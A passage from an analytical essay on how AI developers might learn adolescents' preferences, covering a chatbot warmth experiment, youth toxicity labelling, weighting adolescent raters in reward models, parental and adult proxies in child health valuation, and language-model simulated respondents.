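Kim and colleagues found that adolescents who chose the relational chatbot had somewhat worse family relationships and more anxiety than those who chose the transparent one. On scales where the reference population averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10, parent-reported family relationships averaged 46.6 in the relational group and 51.9 in the transparent group. Self-reported anxiety averaged 51.3 and 44.9, respectively. Stress was also higher in the relational group. Peer relationships were worse in the relational group than among adolescents who liked both chatbots equally, while depressive symptoms did not differ significantly.

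This could be a reason to discount the choice. If loneliness makes a chatbot's affection more attractive, giving lonely adolescents what they choose might leave them with even less reason to seek out people. Kim and colleagues raise this risk, though they did not measure dependence on AI. A single survey also cannot show whether poor relationships lead to the preference, whether using such chatbots harms relationships, or whether something else explains both.

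However, the relational group doesn't appear to have been troubled. Their average anxiety was almost exactly normal for their age, while the 35 or so adolescents who chose the transparent chatbot were markedly calmer than average. Preference was also only weakly related to these measures, accounting for about 3–5% of the variation in each. Two-thirds of the adolescents in the comparison chose the relational chatbot, and most of them presumably had no serious problems.

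Even among lonely adolescents, a preference that comes from a need isn't necessarily mistaken. Someone with poor eyesight wants larger print because of it, and that's a good reason to provide it. A girl with nobody to talk to has more reason than her classmates to want a warm reply. It is unclear whether the reply meets her need or only makes it easier to bear for an evening.

Teenagers discuss this among themselves. Zhu (2026), in *AI Is Turning Too Human*, analysed 11,083 posts about AI from r/teenagers, a Reddit forum, using language models to sort them into themes that researchers had reviewed. One poster used Character.AI because they had "no one else to talk to". Another felt appreciated by ChatGPT and Gemini, then decided that it was "just artificial connection" and like talking to a mirror. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared posts about AI companions from teenagers and parents.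 Attachment or dependence came up in 18.9% of the teenagers' posts and 15.8% of the parents', so at least some adolescents see the danger. People who post on Reddit are not typical of their age group, but their posts show that the same person can like an AI's warmth and have doubts about it.

Reminding users that they are talking to a machine may not solve the problem. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, examined 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers and found accounts of comfort, practice for real relationships, and dependence. Users who knew the AI was artificial still described guilt, grief and a sense of obligation towards it.

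We can't tell from the experiment which part of the relational style adolescents wanted. The relational chatbot was warm, spoke in the first person, praised the student and claimed to care. The other chatbot avoided all this and cited research. An adolescent might have wanted the sympathy and been indifferent to the claim, or might only have disliked the other chatbot's talk of "many students". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the transcripts may have differed in warmth, and they suggest varying narrower features one at a time. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), an expert review to which Kim contributed, also treats a chatbot's human-likeness as something designers can adjust. A third transcript could keep the sympathy and drop the claim to care. If most adolescents liked it as much as the relational one, a developer could meet their need without having its chatbot pretend to care.

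Until somebody tries this, it is reasonable to treat the adolescents' choice as good evidence that they want warmth, but as much weaker evidence that they want a chatbot to promise that it will always be there.

### Messages that adults consider harmless

Li and colleagues recruited 66 people aged 13 to 21 in China to find messages that adults consider harmless but young people find toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone out of a discussion. After 50 practice items, participants labelled messages over 15 days in an app built for the study. They recorded the type of toxicity, who had sent the message and how risky it was.

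The dataset has 5,092 messages from two sources. Participants first submitted hurtful messages they had received online, and three adult researchers kept only the 1,794 that they considered harmless. Each participant then judged 300 texts from public datasets that adults had labelled as harmless, which added 3,298 messages that a young person called toxic.

Despite the dataset's size, only five participants were under 16, and they supplied 334 of the messages, or about 7%. More than half of the participants were 19 to 21, and the average age was 18.2, so the dataset mostly represents people near the minimum age for ordinary rater pools.

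Because the researchers removed everything that adults found toxic, the dataset can't show how often young people and adults disagree. If all 66 participants finished their 300 texts, they called about 17% of them toxic. A new group of adults might have done the same, since raters often disagree with one another. The dataset also can't include texts that adults found toxic but young people did not.

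Li and colleagues report that participants tolerated more from friends and partners than from strangers. This is hard to reconcile with their method. All the non-toxic texts in that analysis came from the public datasets, and the researchers counted the writers as strangers. Every message from a friend in the analysis was therefore one a participant had called toxic, which ought to make friends look worse than strangers. The researchers also don't explain how they got from 5,092 to the 3,588 toxic messages they used in the analysis.

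The finding that hurtful messages from family members seemed especially risky avoids this problem, because it compares only messages that participants had called toxic. But participants had received all the family messages themselves, whereas most of the strangers' messages came from datasets and were aimed at other people. People may find a message riskier when it is about them, regardless of who sent it.

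To measure disagreement between young people and outside annotators properly, researchers have to show both groups the same unfiltered material. In *Personally Targeted Risk vs. Humor*, Park, Gracie and colleagues compared young people's judgments of media shared privately on Instagram with those of outside annotators, and found that the two groups perceived risk differently. Age may not be the main reason, because outsiders also lack the history behind a private joke. Adding a group of adolescent outsiders would help separate the effect of age from that of context.

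Even a young person's own labels are incomplete. *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety* (2025) describes a project in which young people uploaded their Instagram messages and flagged the risky ones. The group that reported the most self-harm offline had no self-harm content in its unsafe conversations, which were more often sexual, so a developer relying on the messages alone would have missed the self-harm.

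### Interviews, workshops and panels

Surveys and annotation tasks only cover what researchers think to include. Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, argue that most research on young people and AI gives them tasks designed by adults. They analysed discussions among 4,172 members of Character.AI's official group on Discord, a chat platform. Half of the most engaged users were 13 to 17, and 59% created their own characters. They talked to characters who soothed them, but also to tricksters, narrators and versions of themselves. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study had to choose between two advisers, so they could not have asked for a trickster.

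Co-design lets participants invent the options. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), young children brought in their own toys and imagined them having AI. Of 71 toys, 33 were stuffed animals, 11 were vehicles and 10 were media characters. Most children wanted a companion or helper, and they described its personality as well as what it should do. This method works at ages when written comparisons would not, but the toy a child brings, such as a teddy bear, partly determines the kind of AI she designs.

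Older children can also look for faults in existing systems. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), 17 teenagers took part in workshops, tested AI for problematic behaviour and wrote reports in a prototype tool. The researchers judged their audits insightful.

*AI Is Changing Teens' Lives* (Fischer, Harrison and Figueroa, 2026) draws on interviews and discussion sessions with dozens of teenagers and with AI developers. Fischer was a high school senior when it appeared. Many of the teenagers said that notices telling them they were talking to an AI were easy to ignore, and they preferred a chatbot that nudged them towards people or offline activities during the conversation. Most thought that bans alone would fail, because young people would get around them and might end up with worse products. They didn't want AI to replace therapists, but thought it could help when they couldn't easily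 reach one.

These answers are useful because they go beyond the options in a typical survey. Kim and colleagues compared a chatbot that claims to care with one that explains it cannot. These teenagers suggested a chatbot that sends them back to their friends. Fischer and colleagues propose permanent teen advisory councils, co-design sessions and online consultations, with paid participants from a wide range of ages and backgrounds. They compare this to allcove, a Californian network of youth mental health centres with young advisers, where Harrison is programme director.

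It is hard to find a system that any of this work changed. Fischer and colleagues name none, and the teenagers in the auditing workshops filed their reports in a prototype, not with a company that had promised to act on them. OpenAI's consultation on Study Hours comes closest to a known effect. A developer could show a panel's influence by publishing the question, the panel's answer and the decision that followed, including cases where it decided against the panel.

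### What happens when a tenth of the pool is adolescent

Suppose a developer does recruit adolescents and adds their comparisons to everyone else's. Kim and colleagues' results show roughly how much would change, if we let the parents stand in for adult raters and leave out people who liked both chatbots equally. Among the rest, 65% of parents and 83% of adolescents chose the relational style. If adolescents supply one comparison in ten, the pooled share is

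$$0.9 \times 65\% + 0.1 \times 83\% \approx 67\%$$

The Bradley–Terry formula turns these shares into a gap between the two styles' scores.

| Source of the comparisons | Relational share | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Parents only | 65% | 0.62 |
| 10% adolescents | 67% | 0.70 |
| 50% adolescents | 74% | 1.04 |
| Adolescents only | 83% | 1.58 |

Including adolescents in proportion to their numbers moves the result by less than two percentage points, because they differ from the parents by 18 points but get only a tenth of the weight. Recruiting more people of every age would make the pooled figure of 67% more precise but would not move it towards the adolescents' 83%. Counting each "both" answer as half a vote for each style gives similar results: 62% for parents, 76% for adolescents and 64% for the pool.

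In this example, a chatbot that gave the higher-scoring reply would give the relational one whichever row the developer used. The size of the gap matters when the developer weighs preference against something else. For example, the developer might subtract one point (an invented penalty) from the relational reply because of the risk of dependence. The relational reply would then score lower than the transparent one under the pooled model, but still higher under a model trained only on adolescents. The developer might be right to override adolescents, but with a pooled model it wouldn't know how strong a preference it was overriding.

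Weighting comparisons by group is the simplest remedy. If each adolescent comparison counts nine times, adolescents have half the influence and the relational share rises to 74%. That is about nine points from what either group wants, and adult users get this compromise too. Heavy weights also waste data, since 1,000 comparisons weighted this way are about as informative as 360 weighted equally.

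A separate reward model for adolescents would keep the 83%, but it would need far more adolescent data. A hundred comparisons of this one pair would estimate the share only to within about seven points, and a reward model has to cover thousands of different prompts. The developer would also have to know which users are adolescents, and age prediction is sometimes wrong.

An intermediate option is to train one model on everyone's comparisons, with the rater's age group as an input, so that it can learn from adults where the groups agree. Li and colleagues tried something similar with models that are now old. GPT-4o predicted whether a young person would find a message toxic with 61% accuracy, which rose to about 68% when they added information such as the participant's age and gender and the source of the message. They did not test age separately, so age may have contributed little to the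 improvement.

Older evidence supports training on the judgments of the people affected. Kim, Razi and colleagues (2021), in *You Don't Know How I Feel*, found that models built on insiders' views of cyberbullying detected a significantly larger share of the bullying posts than models built on outsiders' views. All these approaches require the developer to keep each rater's answers and age group. *CALMA* cites a 2021 argument by Prabhakaran and colleagues for keeping individual labels.

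A model trained on adolescents as a group would still average their preferences. In Kim and colleagues' study, about one in six of those who preferred one chatbot over the other chose the transparent one, but such a model would score the other one higher. For something as simple as conversational style, the developer could let each adolescent choose a setting and change it later.

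## Adults and models answering for a young person

A developer cannot put every question to every adolescent, but it can ask a proxy to answer instead. Parents answer for their children every day, and health economists have asked thousands of adults to answer for children they have never met. A developer can now also generate proxy answers with a language model, without recruiting anyone.

### Three questions for a proxy

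Suppose the developer shows the 14-year-old's quarrel to her mother, along with three replies: A (wait a day, then talk), B (send a message tonight) and a new one, C (talk to your mother first).

| What the developer asks the mother | Her answer | What could show that she is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply would your daughter choose? | B | Her daughter's own choice |
| Which reply would be best for her? | A | How the girl and the friendship fare afterwards |
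| Which reply do you want her to get? | C | Nothing, if the mother is sincere |

Medical ethics calls the first task, predicting what the patient would choose, substituted judgment. It calls the second, choosing what is good for the patient, the best-interests standard. The third is about the mother's own values. Her answer may still matter because parents have some say in how their children grow up, but it may reveal little about her daughter's values.

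If the developer only asks "Which reply is better?", it can't tell which question she answered. The chatbot experiment with 284 families has this problem because its parents may have chosen for themselves or for their children. Any benchmark that parents label under vague instructions has it too. The three questions also call for different proxies. A stranger who has studied teenage friendships may judge the girl's interests well without knowing what she would pick.

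### How adults value children's health

Many health services compare treatments by counting quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Somebody has to decide how much a year in each state of health is worth, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. Ten years in a state worth 0.6 make six QALYs.

Researchers often measure children's health with the EQ-5D-Y, a questionnaire for ages 8 to 15. It asks about walking, looking after oneself, usual activities such as school and hobbies, pain or discomfort, and feeling worried, sad or unhappy. In the three-level version, the child reports no problems, some problems or a lot of problems in each area, which gives 243 possible health states. The child describes her own health, but adults decide how much each problem matters. Under the international protocol, researchers show adults pairs of health states and ask which one they prefer, given their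 views about a 10-year-old child. A second group of adults then places the results on a scale from death to full health.

An adult could take that question to mean what is best for the child or what he wants for her, or he could try to guess what she would say. Lipman, Reckers-Droog and Kreimeier (2021), in *Think of the Children*, point out that respondents may project their own beliefs and goals onto the child. The protocol gives only her age, so one respondent may picture his daughter and another may invent a child.

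The main argument for asking adults is that they pay for public health care through taxes and choose the governments that run it. A practical reason is that some valuation tasks involve weighing a health state against dying sooner, and researchers hesitate to give such tasks to an 11-year-old. In *Comparison of Adult and Adolescent Preferences Toward EQ-5D-Y-3L Health States*, Prevolnik Rupel, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2021) reply that it is the child who lives with the condition.

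Lipman and colleagues add that the taxpayer argument works better for adult health, because an adult taxpayer may need the care he is paying for, whereas he will never again need care as a child. The argument also doesn't seem to justify using adults' answers in place of children's, since taxpayers can reasonably decide how much to spend on children's health and still use children's answers to find out which problems are worst. It is weaker still for a chatbot, since most people affected by a developer's choices have no vote on them, although a parent who pays for the subscription might claim a right similar to the taxpayers'.

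The protocol adopted age 10 simply because earlier studies had used it, according to *Does Changing the Age of a Child to be Considered* (Ramos-Goñi, Estévez-Carrillo and colleagues, 2022). One of those studies was *Can adult weights be used to value child health states?* (Kind, Klose and colleagues, 2015), in which 1,085 adults in Germany, Spain and England rated health states from 0 to 100. Everyone first rated the states while imagining themselves in them. Half then rated them for another adult, and the other half for a 10-year-old. Ratings for another adult differed significantly from ratings for oneself in 4 of 24 comparisons, while ratings for the child differed in 16 and were nearly always lower.

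Other methods give the opposite result. In a time trade-off, respondents say how many years of life they would give up to avoid a health problem. Someone who considers ten years with the problem as good as eight in full health values life with the problem at 0.8. Lipman and colleagues report that adults tend to give higher values when answering for a child than for themselves. Perhaps they are reluctant to give up a child's years, which makes the problem look milder. So adults' answers can make the same problem look worse or milder for a child, depending on how researchers ask.

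### Where adolescents and adults disagree

Prevolnik Rupel and colleagues asked adolescents and adults from online panels in Germany, Slovenia and Spain to choose between the same pairs of health states. The adolescents, aged 11 to 17, chose for themselves, and the adults chose for a 10-year-old. Everyone judged 15 ordinary pairs and three check pairs in which one state was plainly worse.

After removing respondents who failed at least two of the three checks, the researchers kept 2,129 of 2,397 adolescents (88.8%) and 3,109 of 3,926 adults (79.2%). The adolescents were slightly faster, with a median time of 294 seconds against 313. This is good evidence that adolescents can do the task, but it doesn't establish that they do it better than adults, since in Spain they made more logical errors. The paper also reports that 85.8% of adolescents and 84.4% of adults spent at least 150 seconds on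 the task and made no logical errors. That gap is much smaller, and the figures are hard to reconcile with the retention rates, because fewer adults should pass a stricter test, not more.

*Valuing EQ-5D-Y-3L Health States Using a Discrete Choice Experiment* (Mott, Shah and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar UK study with 1,000 adults and 1,005 adolescents. The table compares the two groups' priorities in all four countries, with the adults' figure first. Each figure is the percentage that one dimension contributes to the total penalty for having a lot of problems on all five dimensions, calculated from the average weights in the two studies.

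| Adults / adolescents | Germany | Slovenia | Spain | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking about | 14 / 14 | 18 / 21 | 18 / 20 | 13 / 17 |
| Looking after oneself | 12 / 14 | 13 / 15 | 12 / 14 | 11 / 13 |
| Usual activities | 17 / 16 | 19 / 18 | 17 / 16 | 16 / 16 |
| Pain or discomfort | 28 / 28 | 27 / 24 | 32 / 29 | 33 / 28 |
| Worry or sadness | 30 / 28 | 23 / 22 | 22 / 20 | 28 / 26 |

Adolescents and adults have broadly similar priorities. Nearly every group gives the most weight to pain and worry and the least to looking after oneself. Outside Germany, adolescents care somewhat more about walking and less about pain than adults do, while the German groups hardly differ.

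Mott and colleagues also report that UK adolescents gave less weight to usual activities than adults did, but this result depends on how the weights are expressed. The researchers divided every weight by the weight for looking after oneself, which made up a larger share of the total among adolescents. Usual activities made up 16% of the total weight in both groups.

Small differences can still reverse a choice. In Slovenia, adults considered a lot of trouble with usual activities worse than a lot of trouble walking, while adolescents ranked the two the other way around. Based on each group's average weights, an adult forced to choose between these problems would accept the trouble walking about 55% of the time, and an adolescent about 41%. A health service that could afford to treat only one might choose differently depending on which group it asked.

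Experience of health problems may explain some of the disagreement. In the UK study, 58% of adolescents reported no health problems, compared with 15% of adults, and 44% of adolescents found the problems hard to imagine, compared with 28% of adults. Adults who have had more pain may understand it better. But they may also have got used to having trouble walking and underestimate how much it would affect a 13-year-old, so more experience doesn't always make an adult's answer better.

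The direction of the disagreement varies between countries. *Feasibility, Validity and Differences in Adolescent and Adult EQ-5D-Y Health State Valuation* (Dalziel, Catchpool and colleagues, 2020) used best-worst scaling in Australia and Spain. Australian adolescents gave more weight than adults to worry and sadness, whereas UK adolescents gave less. The methods differed too, but a developer can't get adolescents' answers by applying one standard correction to adults'.

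### Whether it helps to imagine an older child

In these comparisons, the adults were thinking about a 10-year-old and the adolescents about themselves, so the groups might have disagreed because they had different people in mind. Asking adults to imagine a 15-year-old might bring their answers closer to adolescents'.

Ramos-Goñi and colleagues tested whether the imagined age changed the answers of about 1,000 adults in the UK and 1,000 in the United States. Each person judged the same five pairs from five points of view: their own, and those of children aged 5–7, 8–10, 11–13 and 14–15. In the United States, no difference between viewpoints was statistically significant. In the UK, two differences were significant, both involving the 5–7 age group. Seeing the same pairs five times may have encouraged people to repeat their answers, although the order was random.

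In the Dutch study *Age dependency of EQ-5D-Youth health states valuations on a visual analogue scale* (Retra, Essers and colleagues, 2020), 310 university students rated six health states for children of different ages. They gave much the same ratings for a 10-year-old and a 16-year-old. They rated two of the states as less bad for a 4-year-old, possibly because someone helps a 4-year-old to wash and dress anyway. *An investigation of age dependency in Dutch and Chinese values for EQ-5D-Y* (Essers, Wang and colleagues, 2023) assigned each imagined age to a different group, which avoids the problem of repeated answers. Age again made little difference in the Netherlands, but it made more in China, mainly when people imagined a 70-year-old.

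These results also make the flaw in the UK comparison less serious. If British adults weigh health problems much the same for themselves, a 10-year-old and a 15-year-old, then imagining a child probably doesn't explain most of their disagreement with British adolescents. The respondents' own age or experience is a more likely explanation. If a developer tells adult raters to "imagine you are 14", their answers may therefore change very little.

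Many adults find it hard to answer for a young person. Among the Dutch respondents, 53% found it difficult to choose between two health states for a 10-year-old, 45% for a 15-year-old and 34% for a 40-year-old. When Essers and colleagues asked respondents whether they would have chosen differently for themselves, 29% of those who had imagined a 10-year-old didn't know.

### Newer studies and noisier answers

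*Testing the Valuation of the EQ-5D-Y-5L in Adults and Adolescents* (Pan, Ramos-Goni and colleagues, 2025) compared adults with 12- to 17-year-olds in Australia, Canada, China, the Netherlands and Spain, using a newer version of the questionnaire with five levels of severity. Adolescents gave walking 4–66% more weight than adults, depending on the country. They gave pain 8–47% less weight and worry 17–39% less. The differences for walking in Australia and for pain in the Netherlands could be due to chance.

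Adolescents also chose less consistently than adults in every country except Australia. The gap was widest in Canada, where adolescents scored 0.46 on the researchers' measure of consistency, with adults set at 1. At that level, if adults chose the option they preferred 73% of the time, adolescents with an equally strong preference would choose it only 61% of the time. As in other consistency checks, weaker preferences would look the same as carelessness.

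Some responses attributed to adolescents may not have come from adolescents. Pan and colleagues recruited one Australian sample through parents, and 47% of its members left identical comments or comments in other languages. The researchers suspected fraud and dropped the whole sample. The remaining Australian adolescents, who were at least 14 and had signed up themselves, chose as consistently as adults, perhaps because of their age or because the suspect sample had been removed. Mott and colleagues also reached adolescents through their parents. If some of those parents answered for their children, the disagreement between the generations could be larger than the study found.

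*Comparing Adolescent and Adult Preferences for EQ-5D-Y-3L Health States* reports on face-to-face surveys in Hong Kong, where adolescents again gave more weight than adults to walking and looking after themselves, and less to pain and usual activities. They found the task harder than adults did, and the researchers warn that the adolescents' data may be of lower quality. Hong Kong's new official weights, described in *Value set of EQ-5D-Y-3L for Hong Kong*, still come entirely from adults answering as proxies, from a child's perspective. For these weights, 1,001 adults compared pairs of health states and 205 did the time trade-off.

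There is no real alternative to having adults answer for the youngest children. *Valuing health states for infants and toddlers* discusses whether parents should replace the general public as respondents for this age group, since adults may remember being a child but not a baby. For a 14-year-old, researchers can choose whether to use a proxy. In the health studies, those who used one usually did so on principle or for convenience, with little evidence that adolescents couldn't answer the paired comparisons.

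### How well relatives predict

Someone who knows the young person might answer more accurately than a stranger imagining an unnamed child. The best evidence of how much more accurately comes from research on medical decisions. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and a surrogate, often a relative, guessed their answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the guesses were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate, nor were those who had already discussed the patient's wishes.

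A score of 68% may reflect little personal knowledge of the patient. If, for example, patients wanted the treatment in 60% of situations, a surrogate who always said yes would be right 60% of the time without knowing anything about the patient. To find out what a mother's knowledge of her daughter adds, a developer should compare the accuracy of her predictions with that of the most common answer among girls her daughter's age.

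Parents of seriously ill adolescents know some of their children's wishes but not others. In *Congruence Gaps Between Adolescents With Cancer and Their Families*, Friebert, Grossoehme and colleagues (2020) questioned 80 pairs of adolescents and family members. Families nearly always knew that the adolescent wanted honest answers from doctors, but they were much worse at judging how important a natural death was to the adolescent. While 86% of adolescents wanted to talk about end-of-life care early, for example before they became very ill, only 39% of families knew this.

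Structured conversations may help. In *Family-Centered Advance Care Planning for Teens With Cancer*, Lyon, Jacobs and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 30 adolescents and their families to usual care or to three sessions with a trained facilitator. Families who had the sessions were more likely to agree with the adolescent about when to limit treatment. An earlier trial by Lyon's group, with 38 adolescents with HIV and their families, also increased agreement. Both trials were small. Agreement can also rise because the adolescent adopts the parent's view, without the parent getting any better at predicting what the adolescent wants.

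The cancer trial also asked adolescents how much freedom their families should have. All of those who had the sessions wanted their families to do what was best at the time, compared with 62% of the others. These adolescents had told their families what they wanted and then allowed them to depart from it. A developer could likewise ask the girl whether she wants her mother to predict the girl's choices or use the mother's own judgment. She might answer differently for a quarrel with a friend than for a health scare.

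None of this applies directly to chatbots. Families facing cancer have strong reasons to find out what an adolescent wants, but few parents have discussed with their child how a chatbot should talk about a friendship. They may not even know that their child has talked to a chatbot about one.

### Parents and experts reading companion chats

For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected 253 conversations with Character.AI characters, donated by 11 people aged 13 to 21, and chose eight excerpts. They showed these to parents and to people with a background in developmental psychology in 26 interviews, including five pilots. In the main study, each participant read four excerpts, with links to the full conversations.

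Parents tended to rate a conversation as high risk after a single alarming sign, such as a mention of suicide or flirting, while experts looked for patterns, such as lasting dependence or repeated references to self-harm. With the parents' approach, a serious message would be flagged the first time, but so would a dark joke. Waiting for a pattern would produce fewer false alarms but might mean responding too late. Patterns were also harder to identify from excerpts, and some of the full conversations took 40 minutes to read.

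Parents and experts also worried about different things. Parents feared that a character would promote views on sexual behaviour, sexual identity or politics that conflicted with the family's beliefs. That is mostly an answer to the third question, what the proxy wants for the child. The experts worried that adolescents would miss out on the facial expressions and tone of voice they need to learn social skills, which is closer to the second question. Both groups saw some value in rehearsing real relationships, provided the conversation suited the user's age.

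Experts and parents also disagreed about what companies should do. Experts preferred that companies alert adults only in a crisis and build other safeguards around the young person. Parents wanted notifications about a wider range of subjects, including sex, drugs and bullying, along with summaries of risky conversations. An adolescent who knew her mother would receive a summary might stop mentioning those subjects, so the system parents preferred could fail to give them some of the information they wanted.

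The interviews leave the first question open, because Yu and colleagues showed the excerpts only to adults, who were judging other people's children. A follow-up could show the same conversations to the young people who had them, to their own parents and to experts. The young people would say which replies they had wanted, the parents would try to predict those answers, and everyone would judge which replies were harmful. A company could then see whether a parent who objects to a reply has misjudged what her child wants, or knows what the child wants and disapproves.

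### Language models as simulated adolescents

A model can also act as a proxy, most simply when it is given a description of a person and asked for that person's answer. One prompt in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) includes a demographic profile and a set of claims with counterarguments. The model is told to make "a reasoned choice" about which answer someone with that profile would choose, and to explain it step by step. This could suit a question about tax policy, but it seems badly suited to a 14-year-old who is furious with her friend and has not considered any counterarguments.

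A second method gives the model a life story instead of a list of traits. *Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for this and tests it on political and biomedical questions from the Pew Research Center's panel of American adults, and on people's preferences among captions for *New Yorker* cartoons. Life stories brought the simulated answers closer to the real ones than ordinary profiles did. But a 14-year-old has a shorter life to describe, and a model that also writes the story may fill it with what adults expect of someone that age.

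The third method gives the model real survey answers to work from. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) split the questions in a weekly survey into two halves, showed the model the published results for one half, and asked it to estimate the results for the other. A developer could do the same with adolescents by asking 300 of them 30 questions and having the model estimate their answers to related questions.

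*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* expresses the value of such estimates as a number of real respondents, which is a useful way to keep expectations in check. If half of a population prefers reply B, a random sample of *n* people will typically miss the true share by

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

Asking 25 people gives a typical error of 10 percentage points. If a simulation's typical error is also 10 points (an invented figure), then on this simple version of the measure it is as informative as asking about 25 people. Generating 10,000 simulated adolescents instead of 100 would not make it more informative, because they would all share the model's errors.

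Simulated answers have known faults even for adults. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which simulated answers came close to survey averages but varied less than real people's answers. The links between people's characteristics and their answers were often wrong, and sometimes reversed. The results also changed with the order of the options and the way the model took on its role. Errors in how answers vary with age would matter most here, because the developer is running the simulation to learn how adolescents differ from adults.

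Too little variation would also distort a reward model. In the chatbot experiment, 83% of the adolescents who preferred one style chose the relational one, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.58 between the two styles. If a simulation exaggerated that majority to 90%, the gap would grow to 2.20, and the minority who preferred the other style would shrink from about one in six to one in ten.

Comparisons with real adolescents are scarce. The closest is Li and colleagues' test of GPT-4o on hurtful messages, but their participants were 18 on average and current models are far more capable, so the test is weak evidence of how well a model could now stand in for a 13-year-old.

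The errors seem likely to lean towards adults' preferences. Adults write most published text about being 14, including novels, parenting advice and clinical case studies. Adolescents write a great deal online, but often without giving their age, and much of their conversation is private. Developers then train models on adult raters' comparisons. A model might therefore imitate a teenager's vocabulary while choosing the reply that an adult would like a teenager to choose. The developer would then receive a judgment about the girl's interests instead of the prediction it asked for, and couldn't tell this from the answer.

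The health studies suggest a test for this. A developer could give simulated 14-year-olds pairs of health states and see whether they weigh walking and pain as adolescents do or as adults do. The published findings may be in the model's training data, so the test would also need some unpublished answers. The European Social Survey is another possible source, because it includes people aged 15 and over. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) uses this survey to study simulated answers, and its ethics statement warns that such answers may distort minority views and "must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions".

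A developer could still use simulation to find confusing questions before any adolescent sees them, or to guess where adolescents and adults are likely to disagree and recruit real adolescents for those questions first. The developer should also ask real adolescents a random sample of the other questions, because a model that gives adult answers for adolescents will predict agreement even where the two groups disagree.

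## What a young person would want if better informed

A mother who picks reply A because it would be best for her 14-year-old daughter may mean that her daughter would want it if she understood her situation better. In that case, a developer could start with the girl's own choice and correct it. But philosophers disagree about whether a child's good depends on the child's desires at all. If it doesn't, correcting the girl's desires may not reveal what is good for her.

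### Whether a child's good depends on the child's desires

Skelton's *Children and Well-Being* compares the main theories of what makes a child's life go well for the child. A developer would need to find out different things depending on which theory they used.

| Theory | Reply A is better for her if | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | It leads to more pleasure and less pain | How she feels afterwards |
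| Desire theory | It satisfies more of her desires | What she wants |
| Objective list | It brings her more of certain goods, such as friendship and health, whether or not she cares about them | Which goods belong on the list and how the reply affects them |
| Hybrid | It helps her find happiness in such goods | Whether she gets the goods and enjoys them |

Getting what she wants benefits her in itself only on a desire theory. On the other three theories, her choice is mainly evidence about something else, such as what she will enjoy, and better evidence could outweigh it.

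Skelton rejects the desire theory for children because their desires are too few and too shallow to cover everything that matters to their well-being. This argument is convincing for a toddler, who has no opinion about vaccination, but much less so for a 14-year-old with views on friendship, privacy and her own future. In a piece for a general audience, Skelton accepts that any account has to allow for the differences between toddlers, pre-teens and adolescents.

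Objective lists have the opposite weakness. They can count a friendship as good for a girl who gets nothing out of it. Skelton's hybrid theory avoids this by requiring happiness in intellectual activity, valuable relationships or play, but it implies that simple joy at the warmth of the sun adds nothing to a child's well-being. Skelton concedes that a list may be the best theory for children, and that in practice all these theories recommend much the same things. That is probably right for the quarrel, since they would all favour keeping a good friend. They differ more over a chatbot that tells a lonely girl it cares about her. A hedonist would count her comfort in its favour, while someone who holds a list or hybrid theory would first ask whether this is a valuable relationship.

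*Against Welfare Subjectivism* (Lin, 2017) argues against a wider family of theories, on which something is good for you only if you have the right kind of favourable attitude towards it. A newborn's life can clearly go well or badly, but many of these theories require attitudes too sophisticated for a newborn to have. Lin argues that a theory's failure to account for newborns may be reason enough to reject it even for adults.

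*In defence of welfare subjectivism* replies that the attitude that determines a person's welfare can depend on what she is capable of. If she can judge what is good or bad for her in itself, her welfare depends on those judgements, and if she can't, it depends on her desires. A 14-year-old can make such judgements. So a developer who accepted this reply would ask her what she thinks matters for its own sake, such as keeping her friend or being proved right, as well as which message she feels like sending tonight.

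Tomlin (2018), in *Saplings or Caterpillars*, considers whether the same standard of well-being applies to children and adults. If it does, children are like saplings, smaller and weaker versions of trees. Tomlin argues that they are then worse off than adults, because other people control them, they are often upset, and they care deeply about things that don't matter. If different standards apply, children are more like caterpillars. Growing up turns them into another kind of being, and there is no common scale for judging whether the change benefits them. Tomlin leans towards this second view.

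Consulting an imagined adult version of the girl may make sense if she is like a sapling, because the adult may know more about what is good for both of them, but if she is like a caterpillar, the adult would be judging her by a standard that doesn't yet apply to her. Tomlin asks readers to picture children under four and adults over thirty, so the argument doesn't settle the case of a 14-year-old. She has enough in common with adults, including a need for friends and some freedom, that part of what an adult knows should apply to her.

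A developer also has to decide how much her present happiness counts. Skelton's *Children's Prudential Value* examines the position that a good enjoyed in childhood adds less to the value of a whole life than the same good enjoyed in adulthood. If that were true, a miserable year at 14 might be worth enduring for a modest gain at 30. Skelton finds the position puzzling, and a developer shouldn't assume it without argument.

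### Correcting one choice

Idealised-preference theories tie a person's good to what she would desire without ignorance or bad reasoning. Richard Brandt gave one version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He held that a desire is rational if it survives when the person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the relevant available information, at the moments when it could make a difference. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy, and it is supposed to use only facts and logic, with nobody telling the person what to value.

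Brandt expected some desires to fade, including those based on false beliefs and those exaggerated by early deprivation. This suggests how to think about the adolescents with poorer family relationships who preferred a chatbot that claimed to care. A girl's preference would be mistaken if she stopped wanting the chatbot's affection once she vividly understood what it was. If she still wanted it, her preference would stand, even if loneliness had caused it.

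Peter Railton's version, in *Moral Realism* (1986), separates the person who gives the advice from the person who receives it. Lonnie, a traveller, feels ill and wants milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. The separation matters because the two may need different things. A girl who knew everything about her quarrel wouldn't need advice, but she could still want her actual self to get some.

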